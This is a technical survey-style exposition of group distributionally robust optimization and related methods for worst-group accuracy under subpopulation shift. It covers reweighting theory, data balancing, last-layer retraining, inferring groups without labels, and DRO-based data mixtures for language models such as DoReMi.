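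When regularisation keeps a network from fitting every training example, the training objective affects which examples it gets wrong, as in the choice between f1 and f2 in the two-group example. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the data, so misclassifying them adds little to the average loss that ERM minimises. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for DRO.

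### Adding the expected gap to the objective

Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest, which has 3,498 images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss and minimised

the maximum over groups g of { average training loss on g + C/√n_g },

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. This has the same form as the main term of the earlier bounds. The weighting that isolates a group has a second moment of n/n_g, so √(E[w²]/n) equals 1/√n_g. With C = 2, the extra term is 0.27 for the smallest Waterbirds group and 0.03 for the largest. The adversary therefore keeps favouring the smallest group until its training loss is about 0.23 below that of the largest.

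The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Too large a C overcompensates. With C = 4, the model did better on the small Waterbirds groups but worse on landbirds on land.

Agarwal and Zhang handle the same noise with scaled regret, which gives less weight to errors on rare groups and so protects the guarantees for the other groups. The group adjustment does the opposite, making the network fit small groups more closely.

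### What the bounds get wrong and right

The uniform convergence bounds are too loose to be useful here. ResNet50 has more than 20 million parameters, and the logarithm L in the covering-number bounds is at least of that order. For a group of 56 examples, the main term √(2L/n_g) is above 800, while the risk can't exceed 1.

Measuring the size of the class more carefully would not make the uniform convergence bound useful. If a class of networks can fit any labels on a sample twice the size of the training set, it contains a network that is right on every training example and wrong on every example in a second sample of the same size. ERM may never find that network, but the bound must hold for every network in the class, so the largest gap between training and population error is close to 1. A useful bound would have to apply only to the networks that training reaches.

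Two of the theory's predictions do hold. First, smaller groups have larger gaps. On Waterbirds, 1/√n_g predicts that the smallest group's gap will be 7.9 times the largest group's, and the measured ratio was about 15. Second, restricting the class shrinks the gap. On CelebA, the strong penalty cut the gap for DRO's worst group from 59 points to 7 and lowered training accuracy by 7 points.

Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. CelebA's smallest group is 25 times as large as that of Waterbirds, but DRO's worst-group gap under standard training was 59 points on CelebA and 23 on Waterbirds. C has to account for all the other differences between two problems, so it must be tuned on validation data.

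### Why reweighting can lose its effect

When several networks tie, training could still reach any of them. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that under certain conditions ERM and reweighting methods reach the same network. Their result covers both fixed weights and weights that change during training, as in group DRO.

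The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and the example weights only change the multiples. Suppose two examples have inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and labels 1 and −1, and all parameters start at zero. Training can only reach parameters of the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1). Fitting both labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so a = 1 and b = −1, which gives the parameters (1, −1, 0). Putting a hundred times the weight on the second example makes training fit it sooner, but training still ends at the same parameters.

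Zhai and colleagues show that this holds whenever the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero. The loss goes to zero if the weights settle at positive values and the steps are small enough. In their example with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all end at the same parameters.

With the logistic loss, a classifier's parameters grow without limit, and their direction determines the predicted classes. For large margins, the loss on an example with margin m is about exp(−m). Multiplying it by a weight of 10 gives about exp(−(m − 2.3)), the same as reducing the margin by 2.3. That shift becomes negligible as the margins grow. In a linear model, the direction therefore approaches that of the classifier with the largest minimum margin on the training data, whatever the weights.

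Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, so the result for squared loss also applies to them. The difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. If a network trained with a small L2 penalty still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε.

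That last result agrees with the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, where DRO needed strong penalties. Zhai and colleagues say the regularisation must significantly lower training performance. In the theorem, performance means the loss, and accuracy may hardly fall. On Waterbirds, DRO with the strong penalty still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly.

Zhai and colleagues mainly assume that the network is linear or extremely wide and that training continues indefinitely. Critics of wide-network theory argue that such networks barely change their features, so conclusions about them may not carry over to ordinary networks. Early stopping violates the second assumption, and with it group DRO reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on easy tasks, but reply that even with it, methods like group DRO still don't significantly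 beat ERM on harder, real-world benchmarks.

They also discuss ways around their result. One is to use a loss whose tail falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/m. A weight of 10 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, and this factor doesn't fade as margins grow. Another is to rescale the network's scores so that small groups get larger margins. Adding a constant to the scores isn't enough, because its effect fades like the shift of 2.3. The end point of training also depends on the examples and the starting parameters, so more data or better pretraining can help even when weights can't.

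### Throwing data away

Reweighting is fragile, but an adversary that adjusts the group weights can still do better than fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a fixed scheme that samples all groups equally often. Group DRO had the higher worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, at 91.4% against 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA, and 77.7% against 64.8% on MultiNLI.

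Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried a cruder method, discarding examples at random before training until every group was the size of the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and about 3% of the data in CelebA. They tried 50 random settings for each method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments that people have labeled as toxic or not.

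| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Sampling groups equally often | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding down to equal groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averages 82.2% and group DRO averages 81.3%, and the differences on individual datasets are within the noise. Discarding data also made each pass through the data about seven times faster.

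Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because negations appear in only a small part of the data. The network has to learn other features anyway, so the clue does limited damage, and discarding 96% of the sentences does more harm than good. Group DRO can make a milder correction.

The theory of Zhai and colleagues requires positive weights, so it does not cover discarding examples, which sets their weights to zero. The network no longer has to fit the discarded examples, so the end point of training can change. Experiments by Idrissi and colleagues support this. When they allowed only weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling, but by only 1.5 for discarding. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding helps large-margin classifiers when the features have heavy-tailed noise.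 The most extreme training points determine such a classifier, and under heavy tails a large group has far more extreme points than a small one.

### Retraining only the last layer

Pretraining partly explains why 224 photographs are enough to train a large network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found another reason in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary photographs and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

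| Training images | Worst group, ordinary photographs | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% of cases | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, but it recognised birds almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. So ERM had learned features of the birds themselves, but the network's last layer, which combines the learned features into a decision, gave too much weight to the background.

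Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps everything but the last layer and refits that layer on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. The refit is ordinary logistic regression and takes minutes. It works only if the earlier layers have learned the needed features, which they may not have. In one test, each image had a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the digit matched the label in every training image. The digit was so much easier to learn that refitting the last layer couldn't recover the vehicle with high accuracy. Refitting did achieve high accuracy when the digit matched the label in 99% of training images.

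DFR also avoids the problem of zero loss because it refits the last layer on held-out examples, which reveal errors that the training data did not. Kirichenko and colleagues report that refitting on the training data instead works significantly worse.

### Results across more kinds of shift

The datasets so far nearly all have a strong misleading clue. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets with a wider range of problems. To see where balancing helps, they split each network into its features and its last layer and trained one or the other on balanced data. The changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, were:

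| Part trained on balanced data | Misleading clue | Rare attribute | Rare class | Attribute absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

This supports retraining only the last layer when the problem is misleading clues or rare classes. When an attribute is rare but doesn't predict the label, the features themselves need to be improved, and even that helps only a little. As with any reweighting, neither kind of balancing helps when an attribute is absent from the training data.

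Their results also show how much a comparison depends on who runs it. Three papers report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for ResNet50, with the method knowing the groups:

| Paper | ERM | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% | 9.5 |

The figures for ERM vary by more than 20 points, more than most of the differences between methods. Idrissi and colleagues searched widely over learning rates, batch sizes and penalties, and ERM benefited most. Yang and colleagues tried only 16 settings per method, though in this comparison they used the test set to choose among them, which should raise every method's score. In their experiments DFR reached 89.0% on the same data, even when it balanced only the classes. A large gain for group DRO over ERM therefore means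 little unless we know how carefully ERM was tuned.

Pretraining can matter as much as the choice of method. Yang and colleagues used plain ERM to train the same vision transformer from three pretrained starting points. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion. One would expect this if the starting point influences the result and the example weights don't. On the chest X-rays of the CheXpert dataset, however, the same three starting points gave only 40.4%, 47.5% and 48.7%. The largest pretraining collection consists of Instagram photographs, which are presumably of little use for learning to classify chest X-rays.

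Worst-group accuracy isn't always a good target. Among the models tested, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) on their worst class. An X-ray classifier that flags more scans misses fewer sick patients in the worst group but also raises more false alarms, which can go unnoticed if worst-group accuracy is the only measure.

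### Newer work on data, privacy and medical scans

Balancing assumes that equal groups are the best training mix, but the theory gave no reason to expect this. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the question in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, using a model where every feature is normally distributed and the best linear classifier for any mix of four groups can be calculated. Equal groups gave an accuracy of 92.1%, averaged over the groups. A tenth of the mixes they tried, including some very unequal ones, reached at least 91.8%.

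The model also shows which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest, and this is often not a move towards equal groups. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, oversampling towards equal groups left worst-group accuracy at 36.6%, while oversampling towards the calculated mix gave 54.1%. The paper chose the starting mix because its theory predicted a large difference there, so the result shows only that a gap this large is possible. The result for discarding data is harder to use because the table lists a worst-group accuracy for equal groups (83.7%) that is higher than the average over groups (77.7%), which is impossible. The method is probably useful in practice for deciding which examples to collect or label next when the rare ones are expensive.

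Researchers have also tested balancing on medical text. Suppose one hospital contributes notes mainly from patients with a history of drug abuse and another contributes ordinary notes. A classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the drug abuse, and it will fail when the first hospital starts sending ordinary notes too. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compare 19 methods on such shifts, including group DRO, DFR and discarding data. They find that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data is still a strong baseline.

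Differential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about a single training example, makes any form of upweighting harder. The usual private training method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds noise. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, point out that clipping can undo the weighting. On Waterbirds, giving the four groups equal influence means multiplying gradients by about 21 in the smallest group and 0.34 in the largest, a ratio of 62. If every gradient has length 1 before weighting and the maximum is also 1, clipping reduces the ratio to about 3.

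Their algorithm instead draws more examples from the groups that need more weight. Sampling an example more often reveals more about it, so the algorithm also lowers the maximum gradient length for heavily sampled groups, which keeps the privacy loss per step the same. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. But for a fixed privacy budget and a long training run, a group's maximum contribution to each step is proportional to its size. Other groups can therefore still outweigh a very small one, whatever weight the adversary gives it.

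Medical imaging has some of the smallest groups. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) applied group DRO to 734 chest scans with four diagnoses, grouped by combination of diagnosis and gender. Only five of the training scans came from women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was averaged over diagnoses and genders. It was 0.765 for a class-weighted loss, 0.777 for focal loss, which emphasises examples the network finds hard, and 0.804 for plain group DRO. Adding a penalty meant to keep the group weights close to equal raised the group DRO score to 0.815.

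The improvement from the penalty is doubtful. In the paper's formulas, the penalty depends only on the group weights, and the rule that updates those weights does not include it, so it has no effect on the weights or the network. If the code follows the formulas, the five penalty strengths tested amount to five runs of the same method. Those runs scored between 0.759 and 0.815, averaging 0.790, and the scores for both simpler losses fall inside that range. For the women with squamous cell carcinoma, F1 varied between 0.32 and 0.64. With five training scans and a validation set of 155 patients in total, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

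## Groups that are not labelled in the training data

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and often nobody has recorded these labels. An online service may not ask its users about their background. US rules forbid creditors from asking applicants about race or sex, except where they need the information to test for fair lending. Developers may also not know in advance which groups will matter. Without the labels, the learner can't construct the weightings that isolate the groups. It can instead use other approaches, each of which assumes a different family of weightings. It can guard against high loss on any subset above a certain size, train a second model to find a weighting on which the predictor does badly, or guess the groups from an earlier model's mistakes.

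### Protecting every subset above a minimum size

Isolating a group that makes up a share α of the population requires no weight above 1/α. The family of all weightings capped at 1/α therefore covers every group with a share of at least α, and the worst-case risk over this family, the CVaR, is an upper bound on each group's risk. Setting the cap requires only a lower bound on the smallest group's share.

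In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use a χ² ball instead, because it is easy to optimise and did better than other divergences in their tests. They set the radius to (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a 10% group. This is larger than necessary, because putting all the weight on such a group gives a χ²-divergence of only 9. In the two-group example, the larger radius raises the upper bound on f1's group errors from 76% to 100%.

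The bound is tight when all examples in a group have about the same loss, because the examples with the highest losses then make up a whole group. Under the 0–1 loss, these families rank predictors in the same order as ERM, so any benefit has to come through the smooth loss used in training.

### When badly served users leave

Many services retrain on data from their own users, and people who get poor results may stop using them. Hashimoto and colleagues model this in rounds. Let λ be the number of users from a group, R the current model's risk on that group, and b the number of new users who join from it each round. Then

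λ(next round) = λ ν(R) + b,

where ν(R) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the risk rises.

If ν is one minus the error rate, a group with a constant error rate settles at a size of b divided by that rate. In the two-group example, suppose 900 of every 1,000 new users come from group A and 100 from group B. With f1, the service ends up with 45,000 users from A and 250 from B, so B's share falls to 0.6%. With f2, it ends up with 11,250 from A and 1,000 from B, so B's share is 8%. ERM picks f1 whenever B's share is below 1/6, so it keeps choosing the model that drives B away. The total number of users doesn't reveal this loss, because it is nearly four times as large under f1.

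Retraining can even make a fair model unfair. Suppose half the users have the value −1 and half have 1, the model estimates a single number under squared loss, and ν(R) = exp(−R). The estimate 0 treats both groups equally. If chance makes one group 1% larger and the other 1% smaller, ERM moves the estimate slightly towards the larger group. More of the larger group then stay, and the imbalance grows by about a tenth each round until the estimate serves only that group. DRO moves the estimate towards the shrinking group instead, because that group has the larger losses. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that no group's share falls below a set minimum if the worst-case risk stays low enough in every round, though they say this condition is hard to verify in practice.

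One simulation used two clusters of points that a single line could classify well, although the best line for either cluster got only 50% right on the other. With ERM, accuracy on one cluster collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, whereas DRO kept it at about 80%.

They also tested autocomplete systems on 1,000 online workers. The systems learned from tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, mixed in different proportions. Each worker retyped ten tweets from one of the two dialects, then rated the system from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues fed the answers into the model above. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for Standard-American English. At a retention rate of 0.85, the African-American English group would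 settle at twice as many users as at 0.70. However, the workers were copying assigned tweets, and the change over time was simulated.

Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the examples with high losses may not correspond to the demographic groups that need protection.

### Hard examples that are simply wrong

An example can also have a high loss because its label is wrong. If 1% of the labels are wrong and weights can reach 10, the adversary can make those examples 10% of the reweighted data. If 10% are wrong, those examples can make up all of it.

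Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, compared CVaR and χ² training with ERM on the COMPAS reoffending data. On the original 5,049 training examples, both DRO methods did worse than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this five times. On the remaining data, both DRO methods became stable and accurate. This doesn't show that the removed examples were errors, since the procedure would also remove a minority that is hard to predict. Better evidence that label errors harm DRO came from flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random, which made ERM only slightly worse but both DRO methods much worse.

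Their remedy, DORO, drops the share ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies CVaR or the χ² formula to the rest. With a batch of 400 photographs, ε = 0.5% and CVaR at α = 20%, it drops two and trains on roughly the 80 remaining photographs with the highest losses.

No method can fully solve the problem, because a rare group and a set of errors can look the same. Suppose predictor *a* has a loss of 1 on 1% of the training data and 0 on the rest, while predictor *b* always has a loss of 0.05. If the 1% are real cases, the CVaR at α = 10% is 0.10 for *a* and 0.05 for *b*, so *b* is better. If they are errors, *a* has no loss on the clean data and is better. We can't tell from the training data which is true, so either choice may be 0.05 worse than the best. Zhai and colleagues use this argument to prove that DORO's dependence on ε is the best possible. For bounded losses,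 the unavoidable excess risk is of order ε for CVaR and √ε for the χ² ball. At ε = 1%, these are 1% and 10%, before constants.

They report these worst-group accuracies, in per cent, on data with 4 to 16 overlapping groups:

| Data | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ² | χ² with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
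| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO beats the matching DRO method in every comparison, though some differences are within the noise. On CelebA, the best CVaR version of DORO ignored a fraction ε = 0.5% of the images, equivalent to 814 in the whole training set. The smallest group, blond men, has only 1,387 images, so a somewhat larger ε could lead the method to ignore all of them. As ε grew, accuracy on the worst group rose at first and then fell.

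*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the algorithm for having no guarantee of convergence, and notes that dropping the largest losses can fail even on the simple task of estimating a mean from contaminated data.

### Training a model as the adversary

Wrong labels are often scattered at random, while a badly served group tends to share some features. An adversary that can only upweight regions, and not single examples, should therefore find the group more easily than the errors. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train such an adversary alongside the predictor. It takes an example's input and label and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. The example's weight is

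1 + g/(average of g).

The adversary adjusts its parameters to raise the weighted loss, and the predictor adjusts its own to lower it.

These weights average two, so halving them gives a weighting with mean one. Every example then keeps at least half its normal weight, and the adversary controls only the other half of the total weight. If the adversary outputs 1 on a 10% group and 0 elsewhere, that group makes up 55% of the reweighted data. This family is milder than capped weights, and the rest of the population always counts in training.

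The adversary's capacity takes the place of the covering number in the earlier bounds. For a linear adversary, the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, much as the bound for subgroup rules grows with their VC dimension. A large network can memorise examples and give each one its own weight, so the family approaches that of capped weights. The worst case over that family is easy to estimate, but it again reflects wrong labels as much as groups. Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more expressive adversary may overfit to outliers, and they found that a linear one worked best on their small datasets.

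They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. For the group with the lowest AUC, the results were:

| Data | ERM | χ² DRO | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains over ERM are about one point on the first two datasets. AUC for the smallest group in Adult rose more, from 0.875 to 0.942, but DRO reached 0.933 there. Lahoti and colleagues report no notable difference on COMPAS, though the lowest AUC fell by 1.6 points. They suspect noisy labels, and note that race is harder to predict from the other features in COMPAS than in the other two datasets. The adversary can't identify a group that can't be predicted from the inputs and labels.

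They also flipped labels in the Adult dataset at random. With α set to 20%, DRO and the learned adversary performed almost equally until about 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, DRO's performance dropped sharply, as one would expect once mislabelled examples can make up all of the 20% of examples with the highest loss.

In a related approach, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig use a generative model as the adversary (*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2021). An example's weight depends on how much more probable the adversary has made it. Their 2022 paper on parametric likelihood ratios lets any network score the examples, so the adversary no longer has to be a generative model. The method turns the scores into weights that average one within each batch, and penalizes their KL divergence. The authors report that it was more robust to subpopulation shift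 than other DRO methods and needed little tuning. The penalty limits how far the weights can be from one, and the network's capacity limits which examples it can weight differently from the rest.

### Guessing groups from a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trains an ordinary model, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model relies on a misleading clue, such as the background in Waterbirds, its mistakes will mostly be examples where the clue fails. The weight family contains only one weighting, fixed before the second model starts training, so no adversary adjusts the weights in response to the second model's mistakes.

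Other methods infer several groups and run group DRO on them. GEORGE, for example, clusters a network's features within each class. The family then contains all mixtures of the inferred groups. This family is easy to learn from, but it protects the real groups only if the inferred groups roughly match them.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes that condition precise. For losses between 0 and 1, the risk on a real group exceeds the worst risk on the inferred groups by at most ρ. Here ρ is the total variation distance between the real group and its closest inferred group, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. The method splits the training data in half, with one half holding the examples whose features look least typical of their own class compared with the other class. Training then penalises differences in risk between the halves. But only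 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show waterbirds on land, so that group can make up at most 2.3% of either half. Its ρ is therefore at least 0.97, which makes the guarantee empty for that group and means the bound can't explain any benefit the split has there.

Clustering has produced larger gains on tabular data. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, start from TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN classifies a new row by a weighted vote among the labelled training rows. They cluster the model's features within each class and run group DRO on the clusters. Training changes 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model, which control how much each labelled row counts in the vote. In a simulation with two groups of 45% each and two of 5% each, the median share of the vote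 that came from a new row's own group rose from 23% to 56% after training for rows in the small groups.

Across five benchmarks, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, compared with 62.9% for GEORGE. Accuracy averaged over the groups also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%. The gain was smaller on census income data, from 66.8% to 71.1% when the training and test data came from the same state, and in Massachusetts worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. Each evaluation group combines an attribute with a class, and every cluster lies within one class. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the rarer class more weight, which doesn't require clusters.

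### How much depends on labelled validation data

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose a model. Zhai and colleagues chose the training settings and the best checkpoint by worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups. They then chose the checkpoint again on CelebA without those labels. All the DRO methods below use α = 20%, so three figures in the first column differ from those in the earlier table.

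| Training method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by lowest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 |
| χ² | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| χ² with DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

DORO's 18-point lead over ERM disappears, and χ² training falls far behind. Even this test favors DORO, because its α and ε were still chosen in the search that used group labels.

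Choosing a model repeats the original learning problem with a short list of predictors and a validation set in place of the training set. If the learner can't list the groups, it can't measure worst-group performance on the validation set either. Selecting by CVaR on the 0–1 loss is nearly the same as selecting by average accuracy, for the reason Hu and colleagues gave. Zhai and colleagues conclude that no selection rule can be provably better than average accuracy without some assumption about the groups. The methods Michel and colleagues proposed in 2021 for selecting models without group labels fell well short of selection with those labels.

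Some assumptions seem to help. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues found that selecting models by accuracy on the worst class, which needs only class labels, works surprisingly well. Lahoti and colleagues tuned their adversary by overall AUC, and Kim and colleagues also tuned without group labels, so at least some of the gains reported above don't depend on group labels in the validation data.

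Wang and colleagues sort published results by the group labels each method uses. These are worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM, then group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation, to select | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| DFR | Validation, to refit the last layer and select | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
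| ProME | Validation, to refit the last layer and select | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Group DRO | Training, and validation to select | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

The figures come from different papers with different tuning, so small differences between them mean little. XRM stands out because it nearly matches group DRO without any group labels. It trains two classifiers on separate halves of the data and uses their mistakes to infer the groups.

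ProME's results depend heavily on the labelled validation data. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training the network on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before they refitted the last layer on labelled validation data, and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. Even the version without a penalty for differences between the inferred groups reached 90.7%. On this dataset, then, most of the improvement came from refitting, and the inferred groups added little. Refitting on group-balanced training data gave 73.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest group is much larger, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%.

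A learner might do better to use a few group labels directly in training. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) uses group labels on 3% to 15% of the validation data. The lower level of the method fits the classifier's last layer by group DRO, using a second network's estimates of how likely each training example is to belong to each group. The upper level adjusts this second network, the classifier's earlier layers and the strength of the robustness to lower the loss on the worst group in the labelled data. The second network therefore doesn't have to identify groups accurately, as long as its estimates lead to a good classifier.

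They made the test harder by also changing the data inside the smallest group. In CelebA, for example, the blond men wear no glasses in the training and validation images but all wear them in the test images. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.6 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| XRM, then group DRO | 68.8 | 51.4 | 25.9 |
| Separately trained group predictor, then group DRO | 64.3 | 66.7 | 16.1 |
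| Bilevel method | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.2 |

XRM did worse than ERM on CivilComments here, so its strong results on the standard benchmarks don't carry over to every shift. The bilevel method did best on all three datasets. Part of its advantage on the digits comes from training on validation images, because Shen and colleagues rotated the smallest group's images in both the validation and test sets. CelebA is a fairer test because the glasses appear only in the test images. Ordinary group DRO, with group labels on every training image, reached 59.2% there, 17.5 points below the bilevel method.

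## Language models: data mixtures and preference learning

Developers of language models reweight groups of training data at two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a mixture of web pages, books, code and other text, and the groups are topics or sources. Later, developers adjust the model to match people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and the groups are the populations those people belong to.

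### Protecting topics instead of sentences

A language model's loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to that text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so a model with a perplexity of 32 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. Including unrelated text in the training data can raise perplexity. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) reports a perplexity of 32 on new Yelp reviews for a model trained only on Yelp reviews, and 43 for a model trained on 10% reviews and 90% news.

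Minimising the CVaR over single sentences gave much worse results, with a perplexity above 80, because the hardest sentences were often garbled. Oren and colleagues therefore clustered the sentences into 10 topics and allowed only weights that are constant within a topic and at most 1/α. At each step, their algorithm ranks the topics by average loss so far and assigns the maximum weight, starting with the highest-loss topic, until the total probability reaches 1.

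This topic CVaR also needs a correction for difficulty. News is harder to predict than reviews, so with the raw loss the adversary put nearly all its weight on news. Oren and colleagues fit a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one, to every topic and subtract its loss from the raw loss. The difference is a substitute for regret that takes little compute. A bigram model is far from the best predictor for any topic, but that doesn't matter if it falls short by about the same amount on all of them.

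On the 10% mixture, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase that the news data had caused. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, it lowered perplexity by 4 points. The mixture has 5 million sentences, or 500,000 per topic on average, so sampling error in the topic losses is a minor concern.

The worst-case guarantee still doesn't cover this result. Training was unstable for small α, so Oren and colleagues never set it below 20%, which limits the weights to 5. Such weights can raise the share of reviews from 10% to at most 50%, but the test data were all reviews. When the training data were also all reviews, setting α to 20% raised perplexity by about 2 points.

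### DoReMi: using DRO to choose the data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, keep the adversary's weights and throw the robust model away. Their method has three steps.

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on some default mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, by group DRO. The adversary raises the weight of domains where the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's loss. Average the adversary's weights over all training steps.
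3. Sample a new dataset in those average proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

The excess loss in step 2 is the proxy's loss minus the reference's, with negative values for single tokens (words or parts of words) set to zero. Xie and colleagues explain why they use excess loss with three toy domains that share a vocabulary of three words. One domain always uses the same word, one uses all three equally often, and the third uses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. An untrained model that considers all words equally likely has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, on every domain. No training can reduce this on the domain with equally likely words, so the untrained model already minimises the worst-case raw loss, and DRO on the raw loss need not change it. With excess loss, DoReMi gave that domain no weight, the repetitive one 39% and the third 61%. A model trained on this mixture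 had a lower perplexity on all three domains than one trained on equal shares.

Raw loss also failed on real text. With models of 280 million parameters, the worst domain's log-perplexity was 2.66 when the adversary used raw loss, compared with 2.39 for the default mixture and 2.19 for DoReMi.

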